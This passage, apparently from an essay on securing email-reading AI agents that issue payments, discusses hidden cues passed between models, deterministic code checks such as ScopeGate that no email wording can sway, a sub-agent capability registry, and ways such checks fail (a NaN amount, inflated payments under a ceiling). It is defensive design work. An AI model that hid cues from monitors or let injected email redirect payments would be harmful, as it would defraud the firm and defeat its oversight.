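The firm can reduce this risk by having the harness fill in any field the mail reader doesn't need to choose, such as a time or a reference number. Ordinary code could also build the payment order from the remaining fields, so that no other model reads them. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that agents may eventually need a formal or semi-formal language for their messages if nobody finds a way to detect or remove such cues.

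A check in ordinary code, such as ScopeGate's, doesn't share a model's weaknesses, so no wording in an email will make it accept a different account. *When Child Inherits* proposes a similar check for sub-agents, the Agent Capability Registry, which records the resources each role may use. Despite its name, the registry resembles an access list more than a set of capabilities, so sub-agents that should have different rights would need separate roles.

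Failures in code can be correlated too, because one mistake in a rule affects every call that depends on it. ScopeGate's early prototype would have accepted an amount of NaN from any model. Code also enforces only the rules someone has written. To catch an inflated payment below the ceiling, it must check the amount against a record that no model produced, such as a purchase order an employee entered before the invoice arrived.
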